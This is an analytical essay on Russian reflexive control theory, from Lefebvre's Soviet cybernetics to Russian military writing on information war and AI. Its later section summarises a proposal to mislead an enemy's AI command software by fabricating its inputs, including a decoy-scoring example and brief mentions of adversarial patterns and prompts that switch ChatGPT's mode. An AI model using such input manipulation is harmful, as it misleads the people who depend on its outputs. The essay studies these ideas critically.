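# Russian reflexive control theory and its claims for AI in information confrontation

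## What is reflexive control, and how is it supposed to work?

Reflexive control is a theory of influence that the mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre developed in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. It describes how one side in a conflict can try to shape an opponent's reasoning by giving him specially prepared information, so that he voluntarily makes a decision the first side chose in advance. Soviet and later Russian officers adopted the theory for military planning. Western analysts have written about it since the 1980s, and Russian writers now discuss what artificial intelligence might add to it.

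In current Russian usage the theory belongs to a wider subject called information confrontation (*informatsionnoe protivoborstvo*), the struggle between states over information. This struggle has a technical side, concerning systems and networks, and a psychological side, concerning minds. The Russian Defence Ministry's 2011 definition of the related term "information war" covers both. It includes damage to information systems, mass psychological campaigns against a population, and pressure on a state to take decisions that serve its opponents. The American analyst Timothy Thomas quotes this definition in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (2019) and infers that its last clause describes reflexive control, although the clause does not use the term.

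### Origins in Soviet cybernetics

Soviet officials first rejected cybernetics, the science of control in complex systems, as a reactionary pseudoscience. They accepted it only by 1956, when they wanted better technology and fewer serious mistakes in decision-making. This account comes from *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, 1986), a study for the US Naval Postgraduate School based partly on what Lefebvre told its author. In the early 1960s Lefebvre worked at the First Computer Centre of the Soviet Ministry of Defence, in a group under a Colonel Tkachenko. The centre wanted to optimise decisions, and Lefebvre's colleagues relied on game theory, the mathematics of choice between opponents. In 1963 he proposed a different design with three units: one to simulate his own side's decisions, one to simulate the adversary's, and one to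 decide.

Lefebvre's critics replied that a sound plan must guarantee its result whatever the adversary does. In game theory, this means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so the planner never has to guess what the other side is thinking. Lefebvre's answer, which became the core of the theory, was that an adversary decides using information about the terrain, his own troops and the opposing force. Whoever can alter that information can lead him to a choice that looks optimal to him but is actually optimal for the other side.

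Lefebvre also belonged to the Moscow Methodological Circle, a school of thought around the philosopher G. P. Shchedrovitsky. Saíz Lasheras (2025) stresses this scientific setting in *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*. He regards reflexive control as a modelling tool similar to game theory and complains that Western writers habitually link it to "hybrid war", although Russian authors do not mention it in that debate.

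De Kievit (2023) dates the term "reflexive control" to 1965. Vladimir Lefebvre, who invented the theory, published the book *Conflicting Structures* two years later, and in 1968 a KGB officer named Panov wrote a classified report on his work. According to Lefebvre, the subject became secret soon afterwards. His colleague Stuart Umpleby recalls in *Vladimir Lefebvre's Theory of Two Systems of Ethical Cognition* that by the early 1980s Lefebvre was living in the United States and teaching at the University of California, Irvine. There he extended his algebra to ethics, arguing that Western culture forbids bad means to a good end and that Soviet culture permitted them. He also wrote about reflexive control for American readers, and the English definition that most Western authors now repeat comes from a report he published in Colorado in 1984. Much of the early history in English therefore comes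 from Lefebvre himself, who was anxious for Americans to take the theory more seriously.

### Deception, maskirovka and perception management

*Conflicting Structures*, as quoted in Klarić and Mandić's *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control*, defines reflexive control very broadly as the process by which one party transfers to another the grounds for making decisions, and attributes all provocation, lying and deception to it. On that reading, every successful lie is a case of reflexive control, and the term adds little to "deception". Ordinary deception succeeds when the opponent believes something false, but in later usage reflexive control succeeds only if he takes a particular decision, and the sender must have worked out beforehand how the belief would lead to it. The information need not be false. V. N. Karankevich, writing in 2006 in *Military Thought*, the Russian Defence Ministry's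 theoretical journal, allowed for partly true information under certain conditions.

Reflexive control aims to lead the enemy to a decision chosen for him, which distinguishes it from maskirovka, the Russian military practice of concealment, decoys and deception. Maskirovka is much older, and the Russian army had a school for it by 1904. If the enemy never finds a tank column, maskirovka has succeeded even if no enemy commander changes his plans because of it. Kamphuis (2018), in *Reflexive Control*, calls reflexive control a refinement of maskirovka, which fits if one sees decoys and concealment as means of producing the chosen decision.

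The distinction between reflexive control and "perception management", an American term for shaping what foreign audiences believe, is less clear. Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, describes the two ideas as close in meaning, but says the Russian theory is more about controlling a subject than managing it. The British analyst Keir Giles has observed that Russian sources have partly replaced the older phrase with the American one. Kamphuis sides with Thomas because the Russian idea came first, but that does not show that the two ideas differ in content. The remaining difference is that "reflexive control" implies control rather than influence, which takes more evidence to establish.

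### Working through the opponent's reasoning

Kamphuis explains that the "reflex" in reflexive control is the sender's imitation of the opponent's reasoning, not a knee-jerk reaction in the target.

The sender starts with that imitation, building a model of how the opponent sees the situation, what he wants, and his method for getting from one to the other, which Lefebvre called his doctrine. Two Soviet General Staff officers, V. V. Druzhinin and D. S. Kontorov, drew up a long list of what the sender must know to do this. The list, which Chotikul quotes, covers the enemy's politics, ideology, objectives, the state and organisation of his forces, his psychology, the personal qualities of his leading officers, their relations with one another and their emotional state.

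Next the sender looks for a weakness in the opponent's filter. Russian writers use this word for the concepts, knowledge, habits and experience a commander uses to sort true and useful information from the rest. The filter includes his favourite combat methods, so a commander who has always seen bridging equipment arrive before a river crossing will give great weight to such equipment. It also includes computers, which now process much of the information that reaches a headquarters. Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian military theorist, argued that this could make the sender's task harder. Thomas describes finding and exploiting the filter's weak link as the chief task of reflexive control.

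The sender then supplies information that will pass through the weak point and lead the opponent to infer the chosen decision. The sender must also hide his influence and should avoid repeating a technique, since repetition lets the opponent work out the method. Later officers such as M. D. Ionov turned these ideas into checklists for commanders.

Lefebvre held that the sender could even do without feedback, the return signal that an ordinary control system uses to check its effect and correct itself. Chotikul reports that Soviet experiments demonstrated this, but does not describe their set-up or give any figures. The claim matters because a sender would also need feedback to discover that his model of the opponent was wrong.

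### Degrees of reflex and pictures of pictures

An opponent may also be modelling the sender. Leonenko's scheme, which Thomas describes, gives a commander a "degree of reflex" based on how many layers of modelling he takes into account. The degree is zero if he plans without regard to the opponent's behaviour, and one if he models the opponent but assumes that the opponent is not modelling him. It is two if the opponent has a degree of one and the commander allows for that, and so on.

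According to the Russian texts, the side with the higher degree of reflection is more likely to win. Lefebvre applied this idea to whole societies. He told Chotikul that the United States had a "rank of reflection" of zero and the Soviet Union a rank of one, which was rising fast through deliberate education. Chotikul records no measurement behind either number. Counting layers of reasoning also doesn't measure accuracy, because a commander may reason three layers deep and be wrong at the first. Leonenko partly accounts for this by making the degree depend on analytical ability, general learning, experience and knowledge of the enemy.

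Lefebvre introduced a system of indices in 1964 to keep track of the layers. X is the sender, Y is the opponent and T is the situation. Ty is Y's picture of the situation, Tyx is X's picture of Y's picture, and Tyxy is what Y thinks X believes about Y's picture. Each letter added on the right adds an observer. Other capital letters, such as P for a decision, can take the same indices. An arrow marks the act of control. In Chotikul's summary, the transfer of a decision is written Pyx → Py, meaning that the decision X has worked out for Y becomes the decision Y holds as his own.

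Chotikul lists ten ways of exercising control, after Lefebvre's own book on the subject. They are easiest to follow when grouped by what passes to the opponent:

- **A picture of the situation.** The sender passes on false information about the real situation, or an image of the stage on which the conflict takes place.
- **A goal.** The sender gives the opponent something to aim at, for example by making a threat that provokes an unsuitable countermeasure.
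- **A doctrine.** The sender shapes the rule by which the opponent turns a situation and a goal into action.
- **A decision.** The sender supplies the conclusion ready-made.

Four further entries are longer transformations that begin with the opponent's ideas about how the sender sees him and become usable only at a higher rank of reflection. The tenth, neutralising the opponent's deductions, aims to stop him from reaching any useful conclusion. Chotikul judges that pictures and goals are the easiest to influence and that doctrine is harder. That is plausible, since a commander's picture of the battlefield changes much faster than his training.

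### A worked example

The arithmetic of a feint shows what the theory requires. The example is an invented illustration and comes from no Russian text.

A defender can guard only one of two routes. He values the northern route at 10 and the southern route at 6. Let *p* be the probability he gives to an attack in the north. His expected loss is 10*p* if he guards the south and 6(1 − *p*) if he guards the north, so he prefers to guard the north only when *p* is above 6/16, or 37.5%. He starts at 30%, which makes his expected loss 3.0 if he guards the south and 4.2 if he guards the north. He therefore guards the south, where the attacker wants to strike.

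The attacker stages a feint in the north. The defender thinks such activity is twice as likely before a northern attack as before a southern one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, his odds of a northern attack rise from 30:70 to 60:70, a probability of 46%. This is above his threshold, so he moves north, and the attack comes in the south. His reasoning was correct given what he believed, and nobody forced him into any step of it.

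Now suppose he suspects a feint and thinks the activity is only 1.2 times as likely if the northern attack is real as if it is not. His odds of a northern attack become 36:70, a probability of 34%, so he stays where he is, as he would at any ratio below 1.4. If he thinks the activity is half as likely before a real northern attack, his estimate falls to 18%, and the feint has made him more confident that the attack will come in the south. An attacker with a higher degree of reflex could exploit this by making his northern preparations conspicuous and then attacking there.

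The feint can also fail against a defender who suspects nothing. If the attacker has misjudged what the routes are worth to the defender, and the south matters as much as the north, the threshold is 50% and a rise to 46% does not change the defender's decision. The attacker has to know what the defender believed at the start, what he stood to lose, how much weight he would give to the evidence, and whether he is modelling the attacker.

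### The problem of knowing the opponent

A sender can rarely observe any of this directly. *Reflexive Control and Cognitive Vulnerability in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* notes that traditional research on the theory assumes a sender who ideally understands his victim's motives and tendencies beforehand. Saíz Lasheras reports that Russian critics find the model too abstract for practical use and argue that modelling an opponent's intentions is ultimately subjective, so any calculation based on it rests on conjecture. In *Russian reflexive control*, a study for the Canadian defence research agency, Giles, Sherr and Seaboyer (2018) judged the method complex, slow, fragile and fairly easy to counter once the target knows how it works.

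The theory's supporters have several answers. One is that the quality of the opponent's reasoning does not matter if the sender imitates it thoroughly and accurately enough. This addresses the worry that an irrational enemy cannot be steered, but it assumes the sender has the knowledge that critics say is missing. Another answer is better mathematics. Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2004), of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Control Sciences, built game-theoretic models of agents who act on beliefs about one another's beliefs, and applied them to economics, marketing and politics. An analyst can use such models to work out what follows from a given set of beliefs, but must still find out what those beliefs are.

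Chotikul argues that even if reflexive control never becomes an exact science, it forces a planner to study the enemy, think through moves and countermoves, and be rigorous about his own choices. This is a reasonable case for the theory as a discipline of staff work, but it is a smaller claim than the one Lefebvre made to his critics in 1963, which required the adversary's choice to follow from the information he received.

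## How much did Russian military writers claim it could do?

Russian officers who wrote about reflexive control made claims of three strengths. The most modest is that it can lead an enemy commander into a mistaken decision on the battlefield. A stronger claim is that it can prepare a victory, which armed force then completes. The strongest is that it can be decisive, so that one side wins mainly by shaping the other's decisions, with force secondary.

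The officers who studied the subject in most detail made relatively modest claims. M. D. Ionov, S. A. Komov and F. Chausov wrote in military journals in the 1990s, mainly about misleading commanders before and during combat. S. G. Chekinov and S. A. Bogdanov, whose 2013 article on "new-generation war" was widely noticed in the West, argued that information and psychological warfare could prepare the way for victory. N. I. Turko, who taught at the General Staff Academy, came closest to claiming a decisive effect.

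### Thomas and his Russian sources

English-speaking readers know most of these writers through Thomas, who worked at the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office. For his 2004 article, he drew mainly on Russian military journals of the 1990s and papers from a 1996 Moscow conference. He also spoke to Russian officers and received a manuscript from V. E. Lepsky, a civilian theorist who edited the new journal *Reflexive Processes and Control*. The journal's editorial council included an official of the government communications agency and the deputy head of a Security Council committee, so the subject had some official backing. But articles and conference papers show what officers argued in public, and a general staff may adopt little of it.

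Thomas divides the theory's development into four periods: research from the early 1960s to the late 1970s, practical use until the early 1990s, a "psychological-pedagogical" period over the next few years, and a "psycho-social" period from the late 1990s. He doesn't explain the last two labels. Nearly all the military articles he discusses date from after the Soviet collapse, when the Russian armed forces were short of money and officers had reason to expect a great deal from a cheap method. The Soviets had faced an earlier form of this problem. In *The Theory and Practice of New Generation Warfare*, the Latvian defence analyst Bērziņš (2020) writes that they knew they would struggle to match American investment in technology and looked for alternatives to hard power.

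### Misleading a commander

Ionov, a retired major general, began writing about reflexive control in the 1970s, but called it "control of the enemy" because no Soviet military encyclopedia listed "reflexive control" at the time. In a 1995 article in *Military Thought*, he described measures, coordinated in time, aim and place, that would make the enemy abandon his plan, make bad decisions or react wrongly. Thomas reports that Ionov grouped these measures into four methods.

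Power pressure works through fear, using ultimatums, weapons tests and raised alert levels. It can also mean handing authority to an irresponsible person, so that the enemy has to plan for irrational behaviour. False information about the situation includes mock installations that make a weak position look strong, and important documents lost on purpose.

Ionov's third method is to influence the enemy's decision-making algorithm, the procedure by which he turns information into orders. The sender might publish a deliberately distorted doctrine so that the enemy prepares for a way of fighting that the sender does not intend to use. The last method is to change how much time the enemy has to decide. A sudden attack does this directly. The sender can also pass on information about a similar past conflict, so that the enemy takes it as a guide and decides too quickly.

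Ionov's lists also include limited strikes to put forces out of action, attacks on command systems and key figures, and formal declarations of war. These stretch the concept considerably. A commander whose headquarters has been destroyed, for example, has not voluntarily made a decision chosen for him. If such strikes count as reflexive control, its successes will include many that ordinary firepower achieved, so they cannot be evidence that it replaces firepower.

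In 1997 Komov, whom Thomas regards as perhaps the most prolific Russian military writer on information warfare in the 1990s, described reflexive control under a different name, "intellectual" methods of information warfare. These included pacification, or persuading the enemy that preparations for an offensive are only a training exercise; exhaustion, or drawing him into useless operations so that he enters combat with fewer resources; and division, or convincing him that he must act against the interests of his own coalition. Most of the methods apply before a battle that both armies still have to fight. Only a few go further, such as "pressure", which Komov defined as information that discredits a government among its own population.

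### Turko's claim, and two reasons for caution

In a 1996 conference report, Turko and A. A. Prokhozhev argued that the greatest danger in the tendency to rely on military power came less from the direct use of arms than from the opposing side's possible use of reflexive control through information war. Thomas takes this to mean that Turko thought reflexive control more important than traditional firepower for achieving military objectives.

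That is somewhat stronger than the sentence itself, which is a warning about what an enemy might do to Russia. Turko ranks dangers there and does not claim that Russia could win a war by the same means. Thomas suggests that Turko's view reflected a belief that American information weapons had done more than any others to bring down the Soviet Union. If so, Turko was inferring the power of these weapons from a defeat with many possible causes, and neither the quotation nor Thomas's account of it provides a way to separate them. Turko also saw uses for reflexive control in arms control negotiations and the pursuit of geopolitical superiority. Of the writers in Thomas's article, he has the largest ambitions for the theory and gives the least detail about how a sender would achieve them.

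Ionov was more careful. In a second article of 1995, for the naval journal *Morskoi sbornik*, he told commanders to consider how the enemy might respond to the conditions they meant to impose, and warned that the response would be uncertain. The enemy might discover the operation and start controlling the side that began it. Ionov expected better reconnaissance technology to make discovery more likely. He also thought coalitions were harder to steer than single states, because each member has its own politics and aims and the bonds between members change with events. His remedy included harsh pressure, with examples extending to deliberate cruelty towards civilians and prisoners, so he evidently did not think clever messages would be enough.

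In 1999 Chausov, a naval captain, tried to quantify the risk with a measure called R₀, the difference between two estimates of a plan's effectiveness. The "guaranteed" estimate is the least the plan will achieve whatever the enemy does. The "situational" estimate is what the commander expects it to achieve in the circumstances he foresees.

Suppose one plan would destroy at least 40% of an enemy force whatever the enemy did, and 70% if he reacted as expected. The 30-point difference depends on his reaction. Another plan might destroy at least 50%, and 60% if he reacted as expected. The second plan would destroy less than the first if the deception worked, but more if it failed. Lefebvre's critics in 1963 had wanted planners to rely on the guaranteed figure alone. Chausov let a commander take a risk on the enemy's reaction as long as he knew how much of the result depended on it, although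 the measure does not include the probability that the enemy will react as hoped.

Chausov was still writing about reflexive control in 2017, when he called it the highest expression of a commander's intelligence and talent. His practical claim remained limited, however. He wrote that it could "contribute to the creation of favorable conditions" for a mission and that a commander needed both direct and indirect action.

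### A "decisive factor" in the glossary

In 2018, *Military Thought* published three volumes of military definitions compiled by N. N. Tyutyunnikov. Thomas translated the entries on reflexive control for his 2019 sequel. One entry, dated 2011, describes control based on intellectual superiority over an enemy as "becoming a decisive factor", now and in the foreseeable future.

The rest of the entry is about controlling a battle and assumes that two forces are fighting, so this seems to be a claim of decisive effect within a battle, not a claim that the battle would become unnecessary. Under the definition, one side controls the battle if events follow its plans, which is possible only if its control covers the whole course of the fighting, including the operations it imposes on the enemy. That condition is very demanding, and the entry contains no method for meeting it.

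The wording may have a tactical origin. Also in 2011, S. A. Nesterov and V. V. Stepanov, in a *Military Thought* article on how surface warships should prepare for an air attack, also defined reflexive control as exercising intellectual superiority over the enemy. The phrase had political standing too, since Vladimir Putin had said in 2006 that Russia's responses would rest on intellectual superiority and would be asymmetrical and less expensive. Nobody seems to have had a way to measure intellectual superiority. In 2008, Major General V. D. Ryabchuk regretted that officers had yet to work out how to calculate the two sides' intellectual potential, although they already calculated other capabilities.

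Other entries describe something closer to military staff work. An entry from 2014 defines an "information packet" as a specific technique for controlling an enemy through simulation or disguise. A packet can convey a risk, plant a stereotype or cause a delay. The entry defines a method of reflexive control as a systematic set of these packets, sent to create favourable conditions for a combat task. V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kiriushin used almost the same language in 2015, when they proposed a dedicated force, with its own staff and equipment, to study opponents and advise commanders on what to send. In both cases, reflexive control is meant to help a military operation succeed.

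Thomas draws a stronger conclusion from the definitions. He infers that Russian planners consider reflexive control when they develop an operation, and warns that ignoring it "invites being controlled by the Russians". The inference is reasonable, since officers do not usually keep refining a term for fifteen years without some use in mind. But the warning also assumes that the method works, which definitions cannot establish.

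### Chekinov and Bogdanov's new-generation war

Chekinov, a colonel in the reserve, and Bogdanov, a retired lieutenant general, wrote 13 articles together for *Military Thought* between 2010 and 2017, according to *The Chekinov-Bogdanov Commentaries of 2010-2017* (Thomas, 2020). In a 2012 article on strategic deterrence, they described deterrence as a "reflexive game" in which a state tries to make its opponent envision defeat. They also warned that the danger of information rivalry lay less in weapons than in the opponent's possible use of reflexive control. Turko and Prokhozhev had presented nearly the same sentence 16 years earlier. The repetition shows that the idea had lasted, but it adds no evidence for it.

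Their 2013 article, "The Nature and Content of a New-Generation War", describes a war that an attacker plans long in advance and divides into an opening and a closing period. The article does not use the term reflexive control.

Months before the fighting, the attacker begins a joint campaign of information, psychological, diplomatic and economic measures. He pressures the target population through all available media and persuades the rest of the world that an invasion will overthrow a tyranny and restore democracy. He leaks false orders and data to mislead the target's leaders about the date and scale of the attack. His agents bribe and blackmail officers into abandoning their duties, and supply discontented groups with money and weapons. Propaganda is supposed to demoralise soldiers and civilians until they stop resisting. No-fly zones, blockades and private military companies may follow.

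Reconnaissance and sabotage teams then locate targets for missiles. An electronic attack to disable the defender's systems starts hours before the first launches and lasts up to two days. It merges with an air and missile campaign that lasts several days and opens with strikes on political leaders, command centres, communications, and power and water supplies. In the closing period, reconnaissance units find the surviving defenders, artillery and missiles destroy them, airborne troops surround the remaining points of resistance, and ground forces clear the territory. Chekinov and Bogdanov estimated in 2015 that the opening period of a future war would last about a month.

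In the 2013 article they expect information and psychological warfare to "largely lay the groundwork for victory". Elsewhere they go further and place the decisive battles in the "information environment". But their main figure in that environment is a computer operator directing intelligent machines remotely, and their example of a future weapon is a quantum computer that breaks codes. Both belong to the technical side of information confrontation and do not depend on leading a commander to a chosen decision.

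The article is also inconsistent about ground troops. Chekinov and Bogdanov think it very probable that an attacker will achieve his goals before he deploys any, but a little later they insist that he cannot attain the end goals of the war without them. Perhaps they mean that the outcome is settled before the ground forces arrive to secure it. Even on that reading, the attacker has already destroyed most of the defending units with missiles, aircraft and long-range artillery, so information does not win the war by itself. To show the importance of information superiority, which means knowing more, deciding faster and misleading better than the opponent, they cite the American-led campaigns in the Gulf in 1991, Yugoslavia in 1999, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. Information did not win those wars by itself either, since all four involved heavy bombing.

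Some of the forecast is speculative. The authors expected that an aggressor might use genetically engineered biological weapons to change people's moods and weaken their will, and they listed "psychotronic" effects among future means of attack. In 2011 they had discussed an American research programme on the upper atmosphere that some people believed could cause earthquakes and tsunamis. They offer no more evidence for their confident account of what propaganda can do to an army, so it warrants the same caution.

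### A Russian plan or a picture of Western war?

In April 2014, a few weeks after Russia annexed Crimea, *Russia's New Generation Warfare in Ukraine* (Bērziņš, 2014) presented the article as a guide to Russian strategy. Bērziņš arranged the article's contents into eight phases, from non-military measures to the destruction of surviving units. He wrote that the Russian view of modern war rests on the idea that "the main battlespace is the mind", and that its main objective is to minimize the need for hard military power. He thought events in Crimea showed that reflexive control was "alive and well in the Kremlin".

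Bērziņš changed the original in ways that favour this reading. Chekinov and Bogdanov expected "international bands of militants" to arrive in the target country, but his fourth phase has "Russian bands of militants". He also says each phase starts only after the previous ones have produced results, whereas Chekinov and Bogdanov have several early measures run at about the same time. His accompanying list of ten guidelines for Russian military development, which starts with a shift from direct destruction to direct influence, is adapted from a lecture given in Riga.

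By 2020 Bērziņš had gone further, arguing that new-generation warfare becomes fully operational only when reflexive control is applied to it, and that new-generation warfare as a concept does not presuppose physical force. This is the clearest claim of decisive effect, and it comes from a Latvian analyst's synthesis of Russian writing. It is hard to reconcile with the 2013 article, in which missile and air strikes make up much of the plan.

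The US Army also used the article as evidence of Russian practice. In *Russian New Generation Warfare Study*, Jones, Waddell and colleagues defined "new generation warfare" as Russia's integration of diplomatic, informational, military and economic power. They cited Chekinov and Bogdanov for the statement that Russia uses subversion, economic warfare and psychological operations to weaken a government. But they conceded in a footnote that the term was uncommon in Russian military discussion and that they were using it as Western shorthand.

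Most of the text can instead be read as describing the war the authors feared. The unnamed attacker leads a group of allies, claims to be restoring democracy, imposes no-fly zones and relies on precision missiles and robots. The authors drew their lessons from American campaigns, and Thomas notes that the United States already had many of the systems they discussed while Russia was still developing them. They also wrote that Russia's defence and economic potential had declined over two or three decades and that the country urgently needed to prepare. Much of their advice is about how a defender should protect his facilities, repel an air attack or deter an aggressor by threatening nuclear retaliation.

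Chekinov and Bogdanov also wanted Russia to learn from what they described, so the defensive reading is incomplete. They recommended an information operation to mislead an enemy about Russia's readiness, and said that Russian forces must be able to fight new-generation wars and use indirect methods themselves. Thomas sees the article as both an expression of Russian paranoia about Western progress and a plan to respond to that progress.

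Bērziņš has a more general argument for treating such texts as plans. He accepts that a famous 2013 article by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, was about American ways of war, but he argues that Russian accounts of Western strategy often reveal Russia's own. For example, two Russian analysts, Aleksandr Nagornyi and Vladislav Shurygin, listed ways the West might attack Russia, including supporting separatists and demoralising the army. Bērziņš thinks the list closely matches what Russia later did in Ukraine.

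Armies do copy their enemies, so he may well be right about particular methods. But if analysts always read texts this way, they would treat any Russian description of a threat as evidence of Russia's own methods, and no text could count against that interpretation. An analyst needs separate evidence, from orders, exercises or operations, that Russia adopted the method. Without it, the 2013 article is best read as a forecast of an American-style attack, with some recommendations for Russia. Thomas (2019), in *Russian Military Thought*, likewise warned Western analysts against projecting their own concepts, such as "hybrid" war, onto Russian thinking.

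The phrase "new-generation war" did not last long in Russia. In early 2015 Lieutenant General A. V. Kartapolov, then head of the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate, set out the concept of "new-type" war, which mainly described the actions of the United States and its allies. Jones and colleagues judged that by 2016 the Russian military was more interested in Kartapolov's concept. Thomas (2016) reports in *The Evolution of Russian Military Thought* that Russian officers responded to Western descriptions of their methods by denying that they conducted hybrid war.

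Chekinov and Bogdanov made the same change. Their last joint article, in 2017, mentions new-type war 12 times and never mentions new-generation war. They wrote that the West had waged this kind of war against Russia since the end of the Second World War, using political pressure, sabotage through information and secret services, and that it was more efficient than traditional war. But they also held that armed force and violence remained the main content of war, even though non-military measures had become more important. In traditional war, they added, such measures only strengthen the armed struggle or create better conditions for it. When Thomas reviewed their work in November 2020, neither had published in the main Russian military journals since the 2017 article, and he did not know why.

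## What do Russian writers expect AI to add?

In 1995, Colonel Leonenko argued that computers could make reflexive control harder in some ways and easier in others. A computer processes data and compares options quickly, so it can help a target see that someone is manipulating him. But it has no human intuition, so it may fail to detect a false picture that would make an experienced officer uneasy.

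Leonenko concluded that the sender must act against reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance systems as well as people. These machines do not respond to the things that influence a person. A threat has no effect on a radar, for example, but a decoy that reflects radio waves as a tank does may register as one. Thomas suggests that the sender therefore has two layers to control, the sensors that collect information and the people who draw conclusions from it. If the sensors show a tank column that does not exist, the commander will reason from a false premise.

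This fits the theory as long as a person makes the final decision, because the sensors and software are then part of that person's filter. It fits less well when the machine acts alone, since a missile that homes in on a decoy makes no voluntary decision. Its failure is better described as successful maskirovka.

### Misleading the software that advises a commander

Tikhanychev's *Battlefield informatization*, whose Russian original appeared in the journal *National Security* in 2024, comes closest to a modern version of Leonenko's argument. Tikhanychev, who works for the technology company Technoserv Group, wants to control what an enemy's AI and command software take in, without breaking into the systems. The aim is to lead the enemy into disadvantageous decisions that the sender planned in advance. This is almost the definition of reflexive control, although he never uses the term.

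He writes that sensors collect most of a modern headquarters' information, and that software sorts it and gives operators the results, usually without explaining how it produced them. American deception doctrine, in his view, still concentrates on what the enemy commander will see, think and do. He wants to influence the software that prepares the commander's information. One of his examples is Gospel, an Israeli system that identifies targets for air strikes.

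Tikhanychev treats this as an inverse problem, in which the sender starts with the result he wants and looks for inputs that would produce it. Tikhanychev expresses this with the "Hoare triple" from computer science, usually written {P} Q {R}, which means that if condition P holds before program Q runs, condition R will hold afterwards. Here R is the behaviour the sender wants, Q is the enemy's software and P is the data it receives. The sender cannot change some of that data, but he can fabricate the rest.

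Suppose a program searches for headquarters by giving each site three points per radio transmitter and one per vehicle. A real headquarters with four transmitters and ten vehicles scores 22. If the sender knows this rule, he can put eight cheap transmitters in an empty field, which scores 24 and becomes the preferred target. But if he is wrong about the rule, and the program actually gives one point per transmitter and two per vehicle, the decoy fails because the headquarters scores 24 and the field only 8.

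The sender therefore still has to know how his opponent reasons, but a machine may be easier to study than a person. Tikhanychev points out that developers usually build on one of the few ready-made AI engines. An enemy who obtains a similar engine can experiment on it, but he cannot experiment on a human commander in this way. This is a reason to think AI could ease the theory's oldest difficulty. However, the engines Tikhanychev lists include Midjourney, which makes pictures, and GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers, and he does not show that any army's command system runs on products like these.

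Tikhanychev's evidence consists of small demonstrations. Researchers have designed patterns that stop image-recognition software from recognising an object. Internet users share prompts that switch ChatGPT into a different mode. American protesters stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In each case someone changed a machine's behaviour through its ordinary inputs, but nobody led a headquarters to make the decision an opponent wanted. Tikhanychev says that he has described the task only in the most general terms, and that the main obstacle is describing a military situation precisely enough for the mathematics to apply.

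Articles that link AI to reflexive control by name are hard to find in *Military Thought* or elsewhere. Thomas, drawing on Lepsky, wrote in 2004 that a reflexive control "movement" was influencing Russian work on artificial intelligence, among many other fields. Military writers do not seem to have developed the connection much further.

### A decade of military writing on AI

*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), the broadest survey of this literature, compares Russian and Chinese writing on AI and war. For Russia, Puranen and Kukkola searched a database of military and security periodicals for articles from 1 January 2014 to 14 October 2024. They added articles from foreign-policy journals and used speeches, laws, strategy documents and news reports as background. They coded the references to AI, grouped them into themes and condensed the themes into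 seven "core assumptions". They don't say how many articles support each assumption, so the list shows which ideas recur but not how many officers hold them. They never mention reflexive control in their discussion.

Russian authors' first two assumptions are that AI will help commanders make decisions with incomplete information and that robots will take over combat, reconnaissance and support tasks. A. V. Serzhantov and colleagues, writing in *Military Thought* in 2022, are among those who think AI can decisively affect the speed and precision of command and the effectiveness of fire. They are describing AI's effect on running one's own forces, not on steering the enemy's choices.

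The third assumption, where influence matters more, is that AI is an asymmetric tool that lets a weaker side offset a stronger one's advantages at relatively low cost. K. A. Pantserev (2021) and A. V. Vdovin and K. K. Kostin (2023) apply this to psychological warfare, arguing that information already has effects out of proportion to the effort behind it and that AI amplifies those effects. Puranen and Kukkola concede that Russian authors rarely link AI to asymmetric response explicitly. They infer the link from how these authors describe AI as both a decisive opportunity and a critical threat.

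The fourth assumption is that success in war and peace depends on information superiority. Puranen and Kukkola draw a sequence from V. F. Prokof'ev (2022) and from O. S. Tanenia and Vdovin (2024) in which one side gains information superiority before a war or in its first stage, through better awareness, better decisions and manipulation of the opponent. This makes air superiority possible, which frees ground forces to eliminate the remaining resistance. Chekinov and Bogdanov's 2013 article describes a similar order. Manipulation is only one of the ways to gain information superiority, which prepares a victory that still requires armed force.

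Puranen and Kukkola cite a forecast that AI might make weapon systems five to fifteen times more effective. They take it from V. B. Zarudnitskiy, who headed the General Staff Academy, and from an article on strike aircraft by O. V. Ermolin and colleagues. Their study contains no comparable estimate of how much AI would improve a sender's chances of changing an opponent's decision.

Other assumptions concern the quality of military power, strategic stability and national sovereignty. Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian authors fit AI into their existing theories of information warfare, while Chinese authors expect it to start a revolution in cognitive warfare. They also report that some Russian and Chinese scholars think AI-enabled cyber and cognitive operations can win a war before it begins, but do not name these scholars or describe their evidence. They add that the war in Ukraine has,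 at least for now, turned Russian attention back to winning large conventional wars.

### More about targets than minds

The same balance appears in an April 2021 article in *Military Thought* by V. M. Burenok, a reserve major general and president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. According to *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021), Burenok lists nine military uses of AI. One is information warfare, by which he means online propaganda and counter-propaganda, "information diversions" and bots. Another is attack and defence in cyberspace. The other seven are equipment monitoring, robotics, reconnaissance, command, forecasting, logistics and the planning of future weapons.

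Kuklin (2025), in *Analysis of reconnaissance information about enemy objects using artificial intelligence technologies*, wants to use AI to find important mobile targets quickly enough to strike them. Kovalev (2025), in *Implementation of autonomous digital platforms in the military sphere*, argues that human control over military AI should be more than nominal and that operators must be able to interpret and correct its decisions. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identifies unmanned systems and AI as Russia's two overarching strategic priorities.

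Not all of these writers expect AI to rival human thought. Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI cannot replace the human intellect, which they say is spiritual, moral and ethical as well as cognitive. Someone who thinks AI cannot reproduce human judgement has less reason to trust its predictions of an enemy commander's choices. Puranen and Kukkola also cite the article for the idea that AI extends war into areas where armed violence might not be the main mechanism.

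### AI at each step of reflexive control

These writers cover AI's role in most of the reflexive control process, but unevenly and in scattered remarks. None of them goes through the steps and explains what AI would do at each one.

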